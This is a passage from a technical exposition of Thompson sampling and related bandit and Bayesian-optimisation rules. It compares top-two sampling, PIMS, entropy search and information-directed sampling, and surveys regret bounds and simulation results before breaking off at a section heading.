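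Suppose the leader has mean 1.0 and its rival is known to be worth exactly 0.8. Probability matching gives the leader 98 per cent of trials if its standard deviation is 0.1, but only 60 per cent if it is 0.8, although a trial of the leader is more informative in the second case. The other 40 per cent go to the rival, which has a lower expected reward and about which there is nothing left to learn.

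May and colleagues' remedy replaces each draw with the larger of the draw and the posterior mean, then plays the arm with the highest result. In this two-point case the leader always scores at least 1.0, so it gets every trial until its mean drops below 0.8. In the three-point example the change is small because A, the leader, is the most certain point. B and C lose the trials they would have won with a draw below 1.0 that beat a low draw of A. The rule requires the posterior means as well as the draw.

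### Top-two sampling for finding the best arm

Probability matching is poorly suited to an experiment whose only purpose is to identify the best arm with confidence. Russo (2016) explains in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* that once an arm has a 95 per cent probability of being the maximiser, the rule tests the other arms in only about one trial in 20. Raising that probability to 99 per cent usually requires more evidence about the other arms, which now arrives very slowly. In Russo's simulation with five arms, Thompson sampling took over 60 per cent more measurements than a modified version to reach 95 per cent confidence, and over 250 per cent more to reach 99 per cent.

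The modified version, top-two Thompson sampling, works as follows:

1. Take a posterior draw and call its best arm the leader.
2. With probability β, play the leader.
3. Otherwise, keep taking new draws until a different arm comes out best, and play that challenger.

Here β is the bias of a coin, not the parameter in UCB. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary Thompson sampling, and Russo's default is 1/2.

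Suppose the maximiser probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Top-two sampling with a fair coin gives the three arms about 50, 30 and 20 per cent of trials, with the two rivals sharing their half roughly in proportion to their chances of being the best. Tempered matching with square roots gives almost the same shares as top-two sampling in the three-point example, but here it would give the leading arm 76 per cent. That share would keep rising towards 100 per cent as the evidence grew, while the top-two share would stay near one half.

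Russo also proposes two versions that compute the candidates directly. Top-two probability sampling takes the two arms with the highest maximiser probabilities, which in the example are A and B. Top-two value sampling ranks each arm by how much the expected maximum would fall if the arm were not available. The fall is 0.17 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.11 for C, so the candidates are A and C. The two versions disagree for the same reason that PI and EI do, which is that C is slightly less likely than B to be the best but tends to win by more. As evidence accumulates, the two versions become equivalent.

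Finding a challenger by repeated draws becomes slow just when the experiment is nearly over. If the leader's probability is 95 per cent, it takes 20 draws on average, and at 99.9 per cent it takes 1,000. *SPRT-based Efficient Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits* (2022) proves that this number grows steeply with the number of trials. Shang, de Heide and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification*, replace the repeated draws with a formula. Their version, T3C, picks the challenger j that has the lowest cost against the leader i. For Gaussian rewards and flat priors, the cost when i has the higher mean is

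(μ_i − μ_j)² / (2(σ_i² + σ_j²))

This cost is half the square of the ratio in the two-point formula, so a low cost means that j has a good chance of beating i. In the example, with A as leader, the cost is 0.12 for B and 0.19 for C, so B is the challenger. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) shows that the experimenter can also simplify the choice of leader by using the arm with the best average result so far instead of drawing one at random.

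Many experiments aim both to give participants good results and to reach a decision early. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, show that adjusting β is enough to trade one aim against the other when the population is very large. The goal affects only the share of trials that goes to the best arm. The best division of the remaining trials among the inferior arms is the same for either goal, because the evidence against each of them should grow at the same rate. Thompson sampling and top-two sampling both achieve this division automatically. Lowering β slightly from 1 can greatly shorten an experiment while hardly affecting the total reward. Qin and Russo warn that their theory doesn't suit small populations or nearly identical arms, where it may be better to settle quickly for an arm that could be second best.

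The same idea extends to finding the best m arms. Libin, Verstraeten and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Anytime m-top Exploration*, rank the arms in one posterior draw and play either the m-th or the (m+1)-th, each with probability 1/2. This concentrates trials on the arms whose place among the best m is in doubt. An arm that clearly belongs there, even the best one, needs no more testing.

### Randomising an upper confidence bound

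Another way to randomise is to draw the UCB multiplier instead of the rewards. Berk, Gupta and colleagues, in *Randomised Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound for Bayesian Optimisation*, start from GP-UCB, the UCB rule for Gaussian processes. Its guarantee calls for such a large β that the search explores too much, and its inventors divided the recommended value by five in their own experiments. Berk and colleagues instead draw β in each round t from a gamma distribution with scale θ and shape

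κ_t = ln((t² + 1)/√(2π)) / ln(1 + θ/2)

and then use √β as the multiplier. The shape comes from their regret proof, while the experimenter is free to choose θ. A larger θ gives a larger β on average and therefore more exploration.

In round 5 with θ = 1, β averages 5.8, so a typical multiplier is about 2.4. On the three-point posterior, the rule selects C whenever the multiplier is above 0.75, which would be practically every time. Randomising the multiplier changes the choice only when the draws fall on both sides of a switching point, and how often the rule then chooses each point need not resemble the probability that the point is the maximiser.

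Takeno and colleagues describe an improved version that draws β from an exponential distribution shifted upwards by a constant. The average β doesn't have to increase from round to round, but it still grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so this version may also need tuning on a large grid.

### PIMS: beating the maximum of a draw

Takeno and colleagues' own proposal, PIMS, needs no multiplier. The name stands for "probability of improvement from the maximum of a sample path", where a sample path is a posterior draw of the whole function. The experimenter takes a posterior draw g, finds its maximum g\*, and then tries the point with the highest probability of exceeding g\*:

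x = argmin (g\* − μ(x))/σ(x)

Thompson sampling uses the location of a posterior draw's maximum, whereas PIMS uses only the maximum's height and chooses a location using the posterior means and standard deviations. F-LITE's estimates are also probabilities of improvement, but over a fixed threshold.

In the three-point example, PIMS selects A if g\* is below 1.067, B if it is between 1.067 and 1.1, and C if it is higher. All three drawn values are below 1.067 with probability 0.425 and below 1.1 with probability 0.503, which gives the shares in the table. B is rarely selected because it is the best choice only in a narrow range of thresholds, as with UCB. Each choice matches that of a UCB rule, as it does for probability of improvement, but here the multiplier varies from draw to draw.

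PIMS gives C half of the trials, twice its share under matching, although Takeno and colleagues designed the rule to reduce over-exploration. The over-exploration they had in mind arises when many points are uncertain, especially in high dimensions. Suppose one point has mean 1, a hundred others have mean 0, and all 101 values are independent with standard deviation 0.5. Each of the hundred has a tiny chance of being the maximiser, but the chance that one of them is the maximiser is 68 per cent. Matching therefore sends about two thirds of the trials to points with a poor expected value, seldom to the same one twice. PIMS always chooses the point with the highest mean first, whatever g\* is, because the standard deviations are equal. Readings there reduce its standard deviation, which makes the other points relatively more attractive, so the search can still move on.

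### Choosing the most informative reading

Entropy search uses the maximiser probabilities but does not play points in proportion to them. The experimenter takes the reading expected to reduce the entropy of these probabilities the most. In the three-point example, that entropy is 1.04. A noise-free reading of A would reduce it by 0.02 on average, because A's value is already nearly certain. A reading of B would reduce it by 0.38 and one of C by 0.46, so entropy search chooses C.

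Predictive entropy search calculates the expected fall in entropy in reverse, as the average amount by which knowing the maximiser would reduce uncertainty about the reading. The two quantities are equal, and the experimenter can approximate the second from the maximisers of posterior draws. Max-value entropy search uses the height of the maximum instead of its location, which is easier to handle because the height is a single number. Takeno and colleagues point out that with only one draw of the maximum, this method chooses the same point as PIMS.

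Probability matching never plays a point that cannot be the maximiser, even when that point would be the most informative. Suppose two settings have values θ and −θ, where θ is a standard normal variable, and a third has value 10θ − 100. The third could be the best only if θ exceeded 11, which is practically impossible. But if all readings have the same noise, a reading there measures θ ten times as precisely as one at either of the others. Entropy search therefore chooses the third setting, while matching almost never does. Choosing it makes sense if only the final answer matters, but not if the rewards earned during the experiment also count, because that trial would earn about −100.

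Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014, takes this cost into account. For each point a, the experimenter computes the expected regret r_a of playing it once and the expected information g_a that its reading would give about the maximiser. The next trial goes to point a with probability p_a, and the experimenter chooses these probabilities to minimise

(Σ p_a r_a)² / Σ p_a g_a

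This quotient, the information ratio, also appears in proofs about regret. In the three-point example the expected maximum is 1.20, so the expected regrets of A, B and C are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70. With the information gains above, the ratio is smallest when A is chosen with a probability of about 11 per cent, B with about 89 per cent and C never. C is slightly more informative than B, but its expected regret is much higher. The third setting in the example with θ would also never be chosen, because its regret is huge.

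Computing the information gain for every point takes a lot of computation, for the same reasons as in entropy search. Thompson sampling avoids this calculation, but it chooses each point with the probability that the point is the best, even when a reading there would be more useful than that probability suggests.

### From points to policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets later. It has to choose a policy, which gives an action for every situation. Posterior sampling extends Thompson's rule to this case, an approach that goes back to work by Strens in 2000. The agent draws one complete model of its environment from the posterior, computes the best policy for that model, and follows it for a whole episode before updating the posterior. The agent therefore chooses each policy with the probability that the policy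 is the best.

In the earlier example, an agent had to move right many times to discover the final reward. Keeping the same draw throughout the episode solves this problem, because the reward is +1 in half of the draws, and with any of those draws the agent goes all the way to the end.

### What each rule needs

| Rule | What the experimenter needs | Randomises | Goal it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
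| Highest posterior mean | Means | No | Reward on the last trial |
| Likeliest maximiser | Maximiser probabilities | No | Naming a winner at the end |
| UCB | Means, standard deviations, a multiplier | No | Total reward |
| Probability of improvement | Means, standard deviations, a threshold | No | Reaching a set target |
| Expected improvement | Means, standard deviations, a threshold | No | A good point within few trials |
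| Softmax | Means, a temperature | Yes | Total reward when there is no full posterior |
| Probability matching | One joint posterior draw | Yes | Total reward, including trials in parallel |
| Tempered matching | Maximiser probabilities, a power | Yes | Total reward with more or less caution |
| Optimistic Bayesian sampling | One joint draw, means | Yes | Total reward when the leader is uncertain |
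| Top-two Thompson sampling | Repeated joint draws, a coin bias | Yes | Identifying the best arm with confidence |
| Randomised GP-UCB | Means, standard deviations, a scale θ | Yes, through the multiplier | Total reward with adjustable exploration |
| PIMS | The maximum of one joint draw, means, standard deviations | Yes, through the threshold | Total reward with many uncertain points |
| Entropy search | Maximiser probabilities after each possible reading | No | Locating the maximiser |
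| Information-directed sampling | Expected regrets and information gains | Usually | Total reward when some readings reveal much more than others |
| Posterior sampling for policies | A draw of the whole environment, a way to compute its best policy | Yes | Total reward over sequences of decisions |

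## What can be proved about regret

Regret depends on the true rewards, so a theorem about it has to specify which rewards it covers. A Bayesian theorem bounds the average regret over all problems, weighted by their prior probabilities. A frequentist theorem bounds the regret on one fixed problem, averaged only over the noise and the experimenter's random choices. The two kinds of regret can differ a lot. If a rule has a regret of 10 on 99 per cent of problems and 1,000 on the rest, its Bayesian regret is about 20, but its frequentist regret on each of the bad problems is 1,000.

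The Bayesian theorems are easier to prove, because one property of probability matching does much of the work.

### Splitting the regret

Let A_t be the arm played in round t and A\* the maximiser. Given the history of choices and results so far, A_t and A\* have the same distribution, which is simply the definition of matching. Any score U_t(a) that depends only on the history therefore has the same average at both:

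E[U_t(A_t) | history] = E[U_t(A*) | history]

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, add the left side to the expected regret and subtract the right side, which changes nothing. If f(a) is the expected reward of arm a, rearranging gives

E[f(A*) − f(A_t)] = E[U_t(A_t) − f(A_t)] + E[f(A*) − U_t(A*)]

This holds for any U_t, but it is most useful when U_t is an upper confidence bound. The first expectation on the right is then the overshoot, the amount by which the bound exceeds the true reward of the arm played. The second is the breach, the amount by which the maximiser's true reward exceeds its bound. If the bound is high enough that rewards seldom exceed it, the breach is negative or tiny, so the regret is at most about as large as the overshoot. The overshoot is large only when the experimenter is uncertain about the arm played, and playing that arm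 reduces the uncertainty.

In the three-point example, matching has an expected regret of 0.37 in the next round. With the bound μ + σ, the overshoot is 0.34 and the breach is 0.03. With μ + 2σ, they are 0.69 and −0.32. Both pairs sum to 0.37 because the bound does not affect which points the experimenter plays.

The regret of a UCB rule has a similar split, but only for the bound that the rule uses. If that bound is too loose, the experimenter explores too much. With matching, the bound appears only in the proof, so an analyst can choose whichever one gives the best result. Russo and Van Roy see this as an important advantage in complicated models, where good confidence bounds are hard to design. It doesn't mean that matching always beats a well-designed UCB rule, which they say can be extremely effective.

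For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, they use the split to prove that the Bayesian regret is at most

2 min(K, T) + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T))

This bound holds for any prior, including one in which the arms are related. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds it is about 9,600, hardly better than the obvious limit of 10,000, since each round loses at most 1. But the bound grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Bubeck and Liu later improved the bound to 14√(KT), which is about 4,400 in this case.

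### The Gaussian process bound

For a Gaussian process on N points, Russo and Van Roy adapt a proof that Srinivas and colleagues devised for a UCB rule. Suppose the prior variance is at most 1 everywhere and the noise has variance λ. The proof uses the bound U_t(x) = μ(x) + √β_t σ(x), where μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation before round t and

β_t = 2 ln(N(t² + 1)/√(2π))

With 100 points, the multiplier √β_t reaches almost 6 by round 1,000. With this multiplier, the expected excess of the true value over its bound at any one point in round t is at most 1/(N(t² + 1)). Summed over all points and rounds, the expected excess is at most about 1, however long the experiment lasts.

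The overshoot in round t averages √β_t times the posterior standard deviation at the chosen point, because the true value equals the posterior mean on average. The remaining step is to bound the sum of these standard deviations over T rounds, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √(T × the sum of the variances).

The last step relates the variances to information. A reading at a point with posterior variance v gives ½ ln(1 + v/λ) units of information about f, so the experimenter cannot keep choosing very uncertain points without learning a lot. The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest total that any T readings can give. This limits the sum of the variances to 2γ_T / ln(1 + 1/λ), and the Bayesian regret is therefore at most

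1 + 2√(T γ_T ln(N(T² + 1)/√(2π)) / ln(1 + 1/λ))

Apart from logarithmic factors, this grows like √(Tγ_T).

γ_T depends on how much one reading reveals about other points. With noise variance 1, a thousand readings of the same point give 3.5 units of information, because each adds less than the one before, whereas a thousand readings at unrelated points give 347. If there were always new unrelated points to try, γ_T would grow in proportion to T, and so would the regret bound, making it useless.

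Common covariance functions give much slower growth. Takeno and Iwazaki list the following rates, where d is the number of inputs. The last column ignores logarithmic factors.

| Covariance function | Type of function | Growth of γ_T | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Straight lines and planes | d log T | √(dT) |
| Squared exponential | Very smooth | (log T)^(d+1) | √T |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | Rougher, especially for small ν | T^(d/(2ν+d)), times a power of log T | T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) |

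The logarithmic factors can be large. With five inputs and 1,000 readings, (log T)^(d+1) is over 100,000. For the squared exponential function, the bound therefore gives no useful limit on regret in a typical experiment with several inputs, although it guarantees that the regret per round eventually vanishes. For a Matérn function with ν = 5/2 and two inputs, the bound grows like T^0.64.

For a continuous domain, the proof replaces the domain with a grid that becomes finer as T grows, and uses the smoothness of f to limit the resulting error. Running the algorithm doesn't require a grid. The regret bound has the same form, with ln N replaced by roughly d ln T. Takeno and Iwazaki assume exact posterior draws and ignore the errors of approximate sampling methods such as random Fourier features.

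A bound on total regret is also useful to a chemist who cares only about the final setting. If the total regret after T runs is R, a setting picked at random from those already tried has an average regret of R/T. In general, no method can make total regret grow much more slowly than √T. Scarlett proved in 2018 that any algorithm has expected regret of at least order √T on functions of one input drawn from a Gaussian process.

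No rule can learn if the values at different points are unrelated. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 at a single unknown point and 0 everywhere else. If that point is equally likely to be anywhere, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of T. For general families of functions, they use the eluder dimension to measure how the points are related. This is the length of the longest sequence of points in which the values at earlier points never determine the value at the next to within a chosen accuracy. It is about d for linear functions of d features, ignoring logarithmic factors, and infinite for the single-peak example.

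### The information ratio

The bound above counts all information about f, including information that doesn't help to find the maximiser. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, count only information about which arm is best. For each round they define the information ratio

Γ_t = (expected regret in round t)² / (expected information about A* from round t)

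Information-directed sampling minimises the information ratio. If this ratio is small, the experimenter can have a large regret only in rounds that reveal a lot about the maximiser. In the three-point example, the ratio is about 0.63 for probability matching and 0.42 for information-directed sampling.

Let H be the entropy of the maximiser probabilities under the prior. An experimenter can never gain more than H units of information about the maximiser, because entropy cannot fall below zero. If Γ_t never exceeds some number Γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

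Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ H T)

To bound the ratio for K arms, let d_ab be the change in arm a's predicted reward when one learns that arm b is the maximiser. Under probability matching, the expected regret is Σ w_a d_aa, where w_a is arm a's maximiser probability. If the rewards lie in a range of length 1, the information is at least

2 Σ_a Σ_b w_a w_b d_ab²

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two average rewards can differ when their distributions are close. Dropping every term in which a and b differ leaves 2 Σ w_a² d_aa². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the squared regret is at most K Σ w_a² d_aa², so the ratio is at most K/2.

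This proof drops the terms that measure how much we learn from observing one arm about whether another arm is best. When the arms are related, Russo and Van Roy keep these terms and get a smaller ratio.

| Problem | Upper limit on the information ratio |
|---|---|
| K arms, related in any way | K/2 |
| Average reward linear in d features | d/2 |
| Choosing m of d independent projects and seeing the result of each | d/(2m²) |
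| Results of every arm visible after each round | 1/2 |

For example, a manager who funds 10 of 20 projects in each round has 184,756 possible choices, so the entropy is at most ln 184,756, or 12.1. If the reward is the average result of the funded projects and always lies in a range of length 1, regret over 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,000. Treating every choice as a separate arm gives a bound of over 33,000, which is useless. Using the fact that the reward is an average over projects lowers the bound to about 350, even if the manager sees only the total result. If the projects are independent and the manager sees each funded project's result, the bound falls to 35.

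For K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, the information ratio gives a bound of about 340 on Bayesian regret, compared with 9,600 from the earlier proof. Bubeck and Liu showed that for some priors, no algorithm can have a Bayesian regret below √(KT)/20, which is about 16 here.

The bound also falls when the prior favours some arms. With 100 equally promising arms, H is 4.6. If one arm has a 95 per cent prior probability of being the best and the others share the rest equally, H is 0.43 and the bound is less than a third as large. The Gaussian process bound would not change, because it doesn't depend on the prior means. The regret bound for ToSFiT contains both an entropy and γ_T.

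### When the prior is wrong

All these bounds assume that the true problem is drawn from the experimenter's prior. Russo and Van Roy (2013) show that if it is drawn from a different distribution, the average regret is at most the original bound multiplied by the largest ratio of the true density to the prior density.

Suppose the experimenter assumes a standard deviation of 2 for an arm's mean reward when it is really 1, and the prior mean is correct. The largest density ratio is 2, so the bound doubles. With ten independent arms, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the guarantee weak. If the experimenter instead assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, the ratio has no upper limit and there is no guarantee. This agrees with the earlier finding that understating uncertainty is more dangerous than overstating it.

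### Fixed problems

Frequentist theorems hold for each possible set of true rewards, so they don't require the prior to be right. In 2010, Scott knew of no theorem about the regret of probability matching and could only conjecture that the rule eventually settles on the best arm. May and colleagues proved a convergence result of this kind, but did not give a rate of convergence.

In 2012 Agrawal and Goyal proved that the expected regret of Thompson sampling on a fixed set of independent arms grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Basu and Ghosh describe this as the first such proof for the algorithm. According to Russo and Van Roy, the frequentist work of this period, including papers by Kaufmann and colleagues and by Korda and colleagues, gave asymptotically optimal bounds.

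Optimality here refers to a 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins. Consider any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem of the given kind. For large T, such a rule must play a worse arm a at least about

ln T / D_a

times, where D_a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the arm's reward distribution to that of the best arm. It measures how much evidence one trial gives, on average, that the arm is not as good as the best one. For Gaussian rewards with a gap of Δ and noise variance σ², D_a is Δ²/(2σ²), which gives the 2σ² log T / Δ² trials derived earlier. Thompson sampling therefore gives worse arms as few trials as possible in the long run.

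For two arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, D_a is 0.0204. Over 10,000 rounds, the worse arm gets about 450 trials, so about 45 successes are lost. If the success rates are 0.60 and 0.59, the formula gives 44,000 trials, more than there are rounds. The theorem is then uninformative, even though the regret cannot exceed 100. For the same reason, bounds that depend on the gap are of little use when many arms are almost equally good.

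Agrawal and Goyal's 2013 paper gives a regret bound that doesn't depend on the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. For K arms with binary rewards and independent uniform priors, it is of order √(KT log T). Worst-case regret can grow roughly like √T even though regret on each fixed problem grows only like log T. With two arms and a gap of Δ, the regret is at most ΔT, and for large T it is about (log T)/Δ, ignoring constants. The smaller of these is largest when Δ is about √((log T)/T), where it is about √(T log T). This gap shrinks as T grows, so no fixed problem stays the hardest.

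These results assume a particular, uninformative prior and independent arms. When arms are related, plain probability matching can be worse than the best possible rule. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of this for linear and combinatorial bandits. One difficulty is that matching never plays an informative arm that cannot be the best, such as the setting worth 10θ − 100 in the previous section.

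Several researchers have changed the rule to obtain frequentist guarantees for related arms, for example by inflating the posterior variances or by taking several draws and acting on the most optimistic one. In 2017, Chowdhury and Gopalan used inflated variances to prove a regret bound for Gaussian process Thompson sampling on fixed functions.

Basu and Ghosh study a version of Thompson sampling that occasionally chooses a point uniformly at random. For a fixed smooth function with a unique maximum, they prove that the probability that the draw's maximiser is more than a given distance from the true one eventually falls exponentially with the number of readings. They don't specify how many readings it takes for this decline to begin. Their result also doesn't bound regret, because the proof relies on the random choices. If the experimenter makes these in 5 per cent of rounds, regret grows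 in proportion to T. The result suits experimenters who plan to stop exploring once the maximiser's location is clear.

### Rare but very large regret

A low average regret still allows a small chance of a very large regret. By Markov's inequality, the regret exceeds its Bayesian average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ, so a bound that holds with 99.9 per cent probability is 1,000 times the average. For UCB on Gaussian processes, the regret bound depends on 1/δ only through its logarithm, which is about 7 at the same confidence level.

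Takeno and Iwazaki prove that Thompson sampling cannot match this in general. Their counterexample has two points whose values have prior mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 1/2. The readings have noise variance 1. For constants c₁ > 0 and c₂ = 17,

P(regret ≥ T/2) ≥ c₁/T^c₂

The bad case arises when both values are far higher than the prior suggests. Suppose that T is 1,000, point 1 is worth 10.5 and point 2 is worth 11.5. The experimenter tries point 1 first with probability 1/2, and the reading is far above anything expected. Because the correlation is only 1/2, a high reading at point 1 raises the posterior mean at point 2 by only half as much. If the experimenter stays at point 1 for t readings with average ȳ, the probability of choosing it again is

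Φ( tȳ / (2√((t + 1)(3t/4 + 1))) )

After ten readings at point 1 that average 10.5, the posterior means are about 9.5 for point 1 and 4.8 for point 2, and the chance of trying point 2 in the next round is 3 in 100 million. Point 2 is better by 1, so the experimenter loses 1 in every round at point 1. More readings there don't help, because they give no information about the part of point 2's value that is independent of point 1's value.

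This rules out a regret guarantee that is logarithmic in 1/δ. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret were at most the product of √T, log(1/δ) and some power of log T. Set δ just below c₁/T¹⁷. Then log(1/δ) is about 17 log T, so the bound is far below T/2 when T is large. But the regret reaches T/2 with probability greater than δ.

The exponent is 17 because the proof requires the part shared by both values to exceed 4√(ln T), which happens with probability roughly T⁻¹⁶. One more power of T covers the remaining factors. For 1,000 rounds, T⁻¹⁷ is 10⁻⁵¹, so Takeno and Iwazaki regard the result as a purely theoretical limitation. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, though, so the actual probability could be much higher. The prior also has to be roughly right. If someone enters the rewards in the wrong units, values ten prior standard deviations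 above the mean may be ordinary.

The paper also proves that the average squared regret is at most of order Tγ_T log T, so the regret is at most of order √(Tγ_T log T/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. At 99.9 per cent certainty, the factor due to δ is about 32 instead of 1,000. For the two-point problem, the same result implies that the probability of losing T/2 is at most of order (log T)²/T. The true rate lies between this and T⁻¹⁷.

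Earlier papers by Bayrooti and colleagues reported a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. Takeno and Iwazaki suspect that those proofs fail because they reuse an argument for fixed functions without accounting for the randomness of f. They conjecture that inflating the posterior variances would make a logarithmic guarantee possible.

Suppose a round counts as a miss when the value of the chosen point is more than Δ below the maximum. For linear, squared exponential and Matérn functions, the expected number of misses in T rounds grows only like a power of log T. Most of the regret in a long experiment therefore comes from many small losses.

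For squared exponential functions, and for Matérn functions with ν above 2, they also prove that regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. For Matérn functions, this improves on √(Tγ_T). In the earlier example, the exponent falls from 0.64 to 0.5. The proof relies on f usually being shaped like the top of a parabola near its maximum. As the chosen points gather there, they cover a shrinking region, with less left to learn inside it. The constants depend on how sharp the peak is and how far it rises above the next highest one, neither of which the experimenter knows. The popular Matérn functions with ν = 1/2 and 3/2 are too rough for the theorem.

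### Convex problems

A convex loss function is shaped like a bowl, so it has no local minima where a search could get stuck above the lowest point. In *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025) prove that with one input, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over n rounds is at most of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. They assume only that the loss is convex, bounded and not too steep. With many inputs, however, they show that Thompson sampling "can fail catastrophically".

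The split into overshoot and breach still holds in many dimensions, so if the confidence bounds are reliable, the experimenter must keep playing points whose losses remain uncertain.

Bakhtiari and colleagues do find a high-dimensional case in which the rule works. If the loss is an unknown convex, increasing function of a weighted sum of d inputs, the regret is at most of order d^2.5 √n. They also prove that, for general convex problems, the standard form of the information-ratio argument cannot improve on the best known bound, which is of order d^1.5 √n.

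### Aiming for a distribution

Regret can grow much more slowly if the experimenter doesn't need to find the exact maximum. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, consider an experimenter who wants a variety of good options, chosen with probabilities proportional to

π₀(x) exp(f(x)/τ)

where π₀ is a starting distribution and τ is a temperature. This is the softmax rule applied to the true rewards, and it has the same form as the ideal generator in POETS.

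This version of Thompson sampling draws a function from the posterior, then chooses a point at random from the softmax distribution for that function. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary Thompson sampling. Regret in each round is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experimenter's distribution to the ideal one. This equals the loss in expected reward after deducting a penalty for moving away from π₀.

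At a fixed temperature, this regret grows only logarithmically in standard models. When the experimenter is trying to choose the maximum, an error of size w in the estimated rewards can lead to a point that is worse by about w. With the softmax target, a small error changes the probabilities only slightly, which keeps the experimenter near the top of a smooth objective, where the loss is proportional to w². If the errors shrink like 1/√t, their sum over 10,000 rounds is about 200, but the sum of their squares is only about 10.

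The proof again uses the fact that the draw and the truth have the same distribution given the history. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is the smaller of √(DT) and D/τ, where D measures the complexity of the family of functions and τ is the temperature. As the temperature falls, D/τ grows until √(DT) is smaller, so the result is consistent with the √T lower bound for finding a maximum. If D is about log T and τ is 0.1, D/τ becomes the smaller bound after roughly 650 rounds, ignoring constants. Nobody has yet proved a matching lower bound for the combined effect of time, temperature and complexity.

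### Sequences of decisions

Less is known about posterior sampling for policies in reinforcement learning. Researchers have proved a Bayesian regret bound of order √(H³S²AK) for S situations, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the trivial limit on regret is HK. With 10 situations, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, the proved bound improves on that limit only after about 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants. Boone and colleagues note that nobody has proved a worst-case frequentist bound for the plain version of the rule.

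A variant of posterior sampling separates whether to explore from how to explore. Before each episode, the agent draws one model from the posterior and also fits a model directly to the observed data. If the drawn model's best policy is also optimal in the fitted model, the agent follows the fitted model's best policy. If not, it follows a fixed exploration policy π₀ that has some chance of trying every action in every situation. The agent also explores in a small number of extra episodes, mainly to simplify the proof.

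On a fixed problem with a unique best policy, the variant's regret grows at most like C log K. Let M′ be an alternative environment that looks the same along the best policy's path but has a different best policy. Then C is the largest value, over all such alternatives, of

(reward lost per episode under π₀) / (evidence against M′ per episode under π₀)

The logarithm arises in the same way as for independent arms. The probability that a draw resembles M′ falls exponentially with the evidence against it, so the agent explores until that evidence reaches about log K. Posterior sampling therefore triggers exploration at the right rate for the chosen π₀, with only one draw per episode. But if π₀ is poorly chosen, the agent gathers evidence slowly or loses a lot of reward while gathering it, which makes C large. To reach the best possible constant, the agent would have to adapt the exploration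 policy to the environment as it learns, a problem that Boone and colleagues leave open.

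## Measured performance and known failures

Regret bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can determine which rule performs best in an experiment of a few hundred trials. Probability matching has usually done well in simulated bandit problems, but in Bayesian optimisation it often does worse than expected improvement or an upper confidence bound, mainly because it explores too much.

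### Scott's simulations

Scott compared probability matching with older rules in 100 simulated website tests. Each test had ten versions of a page, with true success rates spread uniformly between 0 and 10 per cent. One version was the current page, whose rate was known almost exactly from a million earlier visits. About 1,000 visitors arrived in each period, and the experimenter updated the posterior only at the end of the period. A test ended when one version's probability of being the maximiser passed 95 per cent, or after 100 periods.

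Dividing the visitors equally lost more than ten times as many successes as probability matching. The best of ten versions has an average success rate of 9.1 per cent and a typical version has a rate of 5 per cent, so an equal split loses about 41 successes per 1,000 visitors for as long as the experiment runs. Matching starts with a similar loss, which quickly falls towards zero as it stops choosing the poor versions. Equal allocation estimates the poor versions' success rates more accurately, but a website owner has little use for those estimates.

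Scott also tested two greedy rules that never randomise. One plays the arm with the highest estimated mean, and the other plays the arm most likely to be the best. Both rules tried the arms one by one for the first ten periods, so Scott compared regret only after that. Probability matching had the lowest average regret, although the difference between it and the second rule could have been due to chance. The greedy rules had zero regret more often, but their regret was larger when they settled on the wrong arm.

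The hardest test compared probability matching with the Gittins index on ten independent arms with an update after every play, the kind of problem for which the index is optimal. Over 10,000 plays, matching earned the least of the four methods tested, and the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.999 per play earned the most. But matching's results varied least between experiments, and it was most often playing the best arm at the end.

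The index stops testing an arm once the discounted gain from learning more about it is less than the reward given up to do so, so it can settle permanently on a slightly worse arm. Probability matching gives up more reward to explore and is therefore less likely to end on the wrong arm. The index did badly in some experiments with a discount factor of 0.8, because a reward ten plays ahead then counts for only about a tenth of its value.

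The largest gain in Scott's study came from a better model. Scott simulated a page with four features that had two, three, four and five settings, which makes 120 combinations. If each combination is a separate arm, 10,000 visitors give each arm about 83 visits and, at a typical rate of 5 per cent, about four conversions. A regression model gives each setting its own effect, so it has only 11 numbers to estimate, and each visit provides information about every combination that shares a setting with the one shown. When probability matching was used with both models, the mean regret over 10,000 visitors was 745 lost conversions with separate arms and 166 with the regression. However, Scott generated the true rates from the same type of regression, so the model was certain to have the correct form.

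*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) helped make the rule popular. In its simulations, Thompson sampling had lower regret than a standard UCB rule, and the gap widened when results arrived late, because a deterministic rule keeps playing the same arm until new results arrive. On an advertising problem, Thompson sampling performed best with the posterior standard deviations halved, an early sign that it can explore too much.

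### Benchmarks in Bayesian optimisation

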